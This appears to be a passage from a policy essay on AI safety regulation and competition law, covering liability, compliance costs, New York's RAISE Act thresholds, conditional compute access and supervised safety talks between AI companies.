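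Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, objects to any special rules in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that the threat of lawsuits already discourages investors from financing dangerous products. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs would also keep enforcing the law if companies captured a federal agency. This is a good reason to keep liability. But liability works less well for disasters too large for the responsible company to pay for, because a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that in court.

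### When safety rules protect incumbents

Licensing and reporting rules can also protect established AI companies from competition. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that politics was moving too slowly to keep up with AI, and called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called an agency to oversee such tests "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He warned that models would wait in long queues for approval while Chinese developers went ahead (Fortune, 2026). But the Trump administration was considering controls of its own, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to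 Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes the industry's alarm at the proposed system for vetting models.

There is some evidence that compliance costs favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. A week later, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They had dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, which made the supplier market 17% more concentrated.

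The cost of complying with safety rules, like a fixed bill for training data, weighs most heavily on small companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, tries to avoid this with a revenue threshold. Only frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Compliance costs jump when a developer crosses the revenue threshold. If they come to $20 million a year (an invented figure), a developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million will spend all the extra income on compliance. Phasing in the duties would help. Revenue is also a rough guide to danger, since a company can build a powerful model before it sells anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no product, at $32 billion in 2025.

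Lawmakers could use training compute instead, but that measure goes out of date. The RAISE Act and California's SB 53 define frontier models as those trained with more than 100 septillion calculations. Grok 4 is probably above that threshold, but Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same, is far below it. A threshold based on test results would track models' abilities more closely, though developers might then hide what their models can do.

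Whether a rule requires a licence or only a report matters more to newcomers than the paperwork itself. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and waits four months for a licence loses $20 million, with no income to cover it. If it only has to file a report, it can keep working. Sacks's objection about queues is therefore strong against licensing, but it barely applies to the RAISE Act.

### Attaching safety duties to access

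A government could give smaller developers a right of access to compute if they accept safety duties. A cloud company would have to serve any customer that proved its identity, protected its weights from theft, tested large models for dangerous abilities and reported incidents. The cloud company might use these conditions as an excuse to reject a rival. To prevent this, a regulator would have to write the conditions, apply them to the cloud company's own AI lab and settle disputes quickly.

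The EU's search-data order already works on this principle, since an auditor must approve a rival's safeguards before Google sends it any records. Nobody has applied the full principle to compute. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later. Even if adopted, the rule would have imposed checks without giving anyone a right to be served.

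*Tiered allocation* increases the duties with the amount of compute. A researcher who wants 10,000 GPU-hours might only have to show identification, while a developer planning a frontier run would need outside testing and strong security. Public programmes already review larger requests more closely, mainly to prevent waste. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that applied tiers to countries. It gave close allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, capped most other countries and barred US adversaries. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. The caps might have limited misuse, but they would also have made chips scarcer in countries that already had few.

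### Supervised talks between competitors

Competitors can discuss safety with officials watching, which makes it harder for them to use the talks to fix prices or divide up customers. The United States has supervised talks between competitors in other industries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate. Officials ran the meetings and kept records, and companies had a defence against antitrust claims only for actions within the approved plan.

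Another option, published in Lawfare in March 2026, is a law modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Such a law would suit incident reports better than a slowdown. Evan Miller, a lawyer, believes that several existing legal routes leave room for joint safety work (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). One is a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. The letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing.

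Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many welcomed official guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidance on collaboration in late 2024 and have not replaced it. A submission from the Mercatus Center notes that they opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked them to cover AI safety specifically.

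So far the government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

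Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which lets outsiders check at least one company's promises. Evaluators could also verify a slowdown without the companies showing each other their plans. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at a certain danger level, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The rule would also bind companies that weren't invited to the talks, so lawmakers would need to hear from them before setting it.
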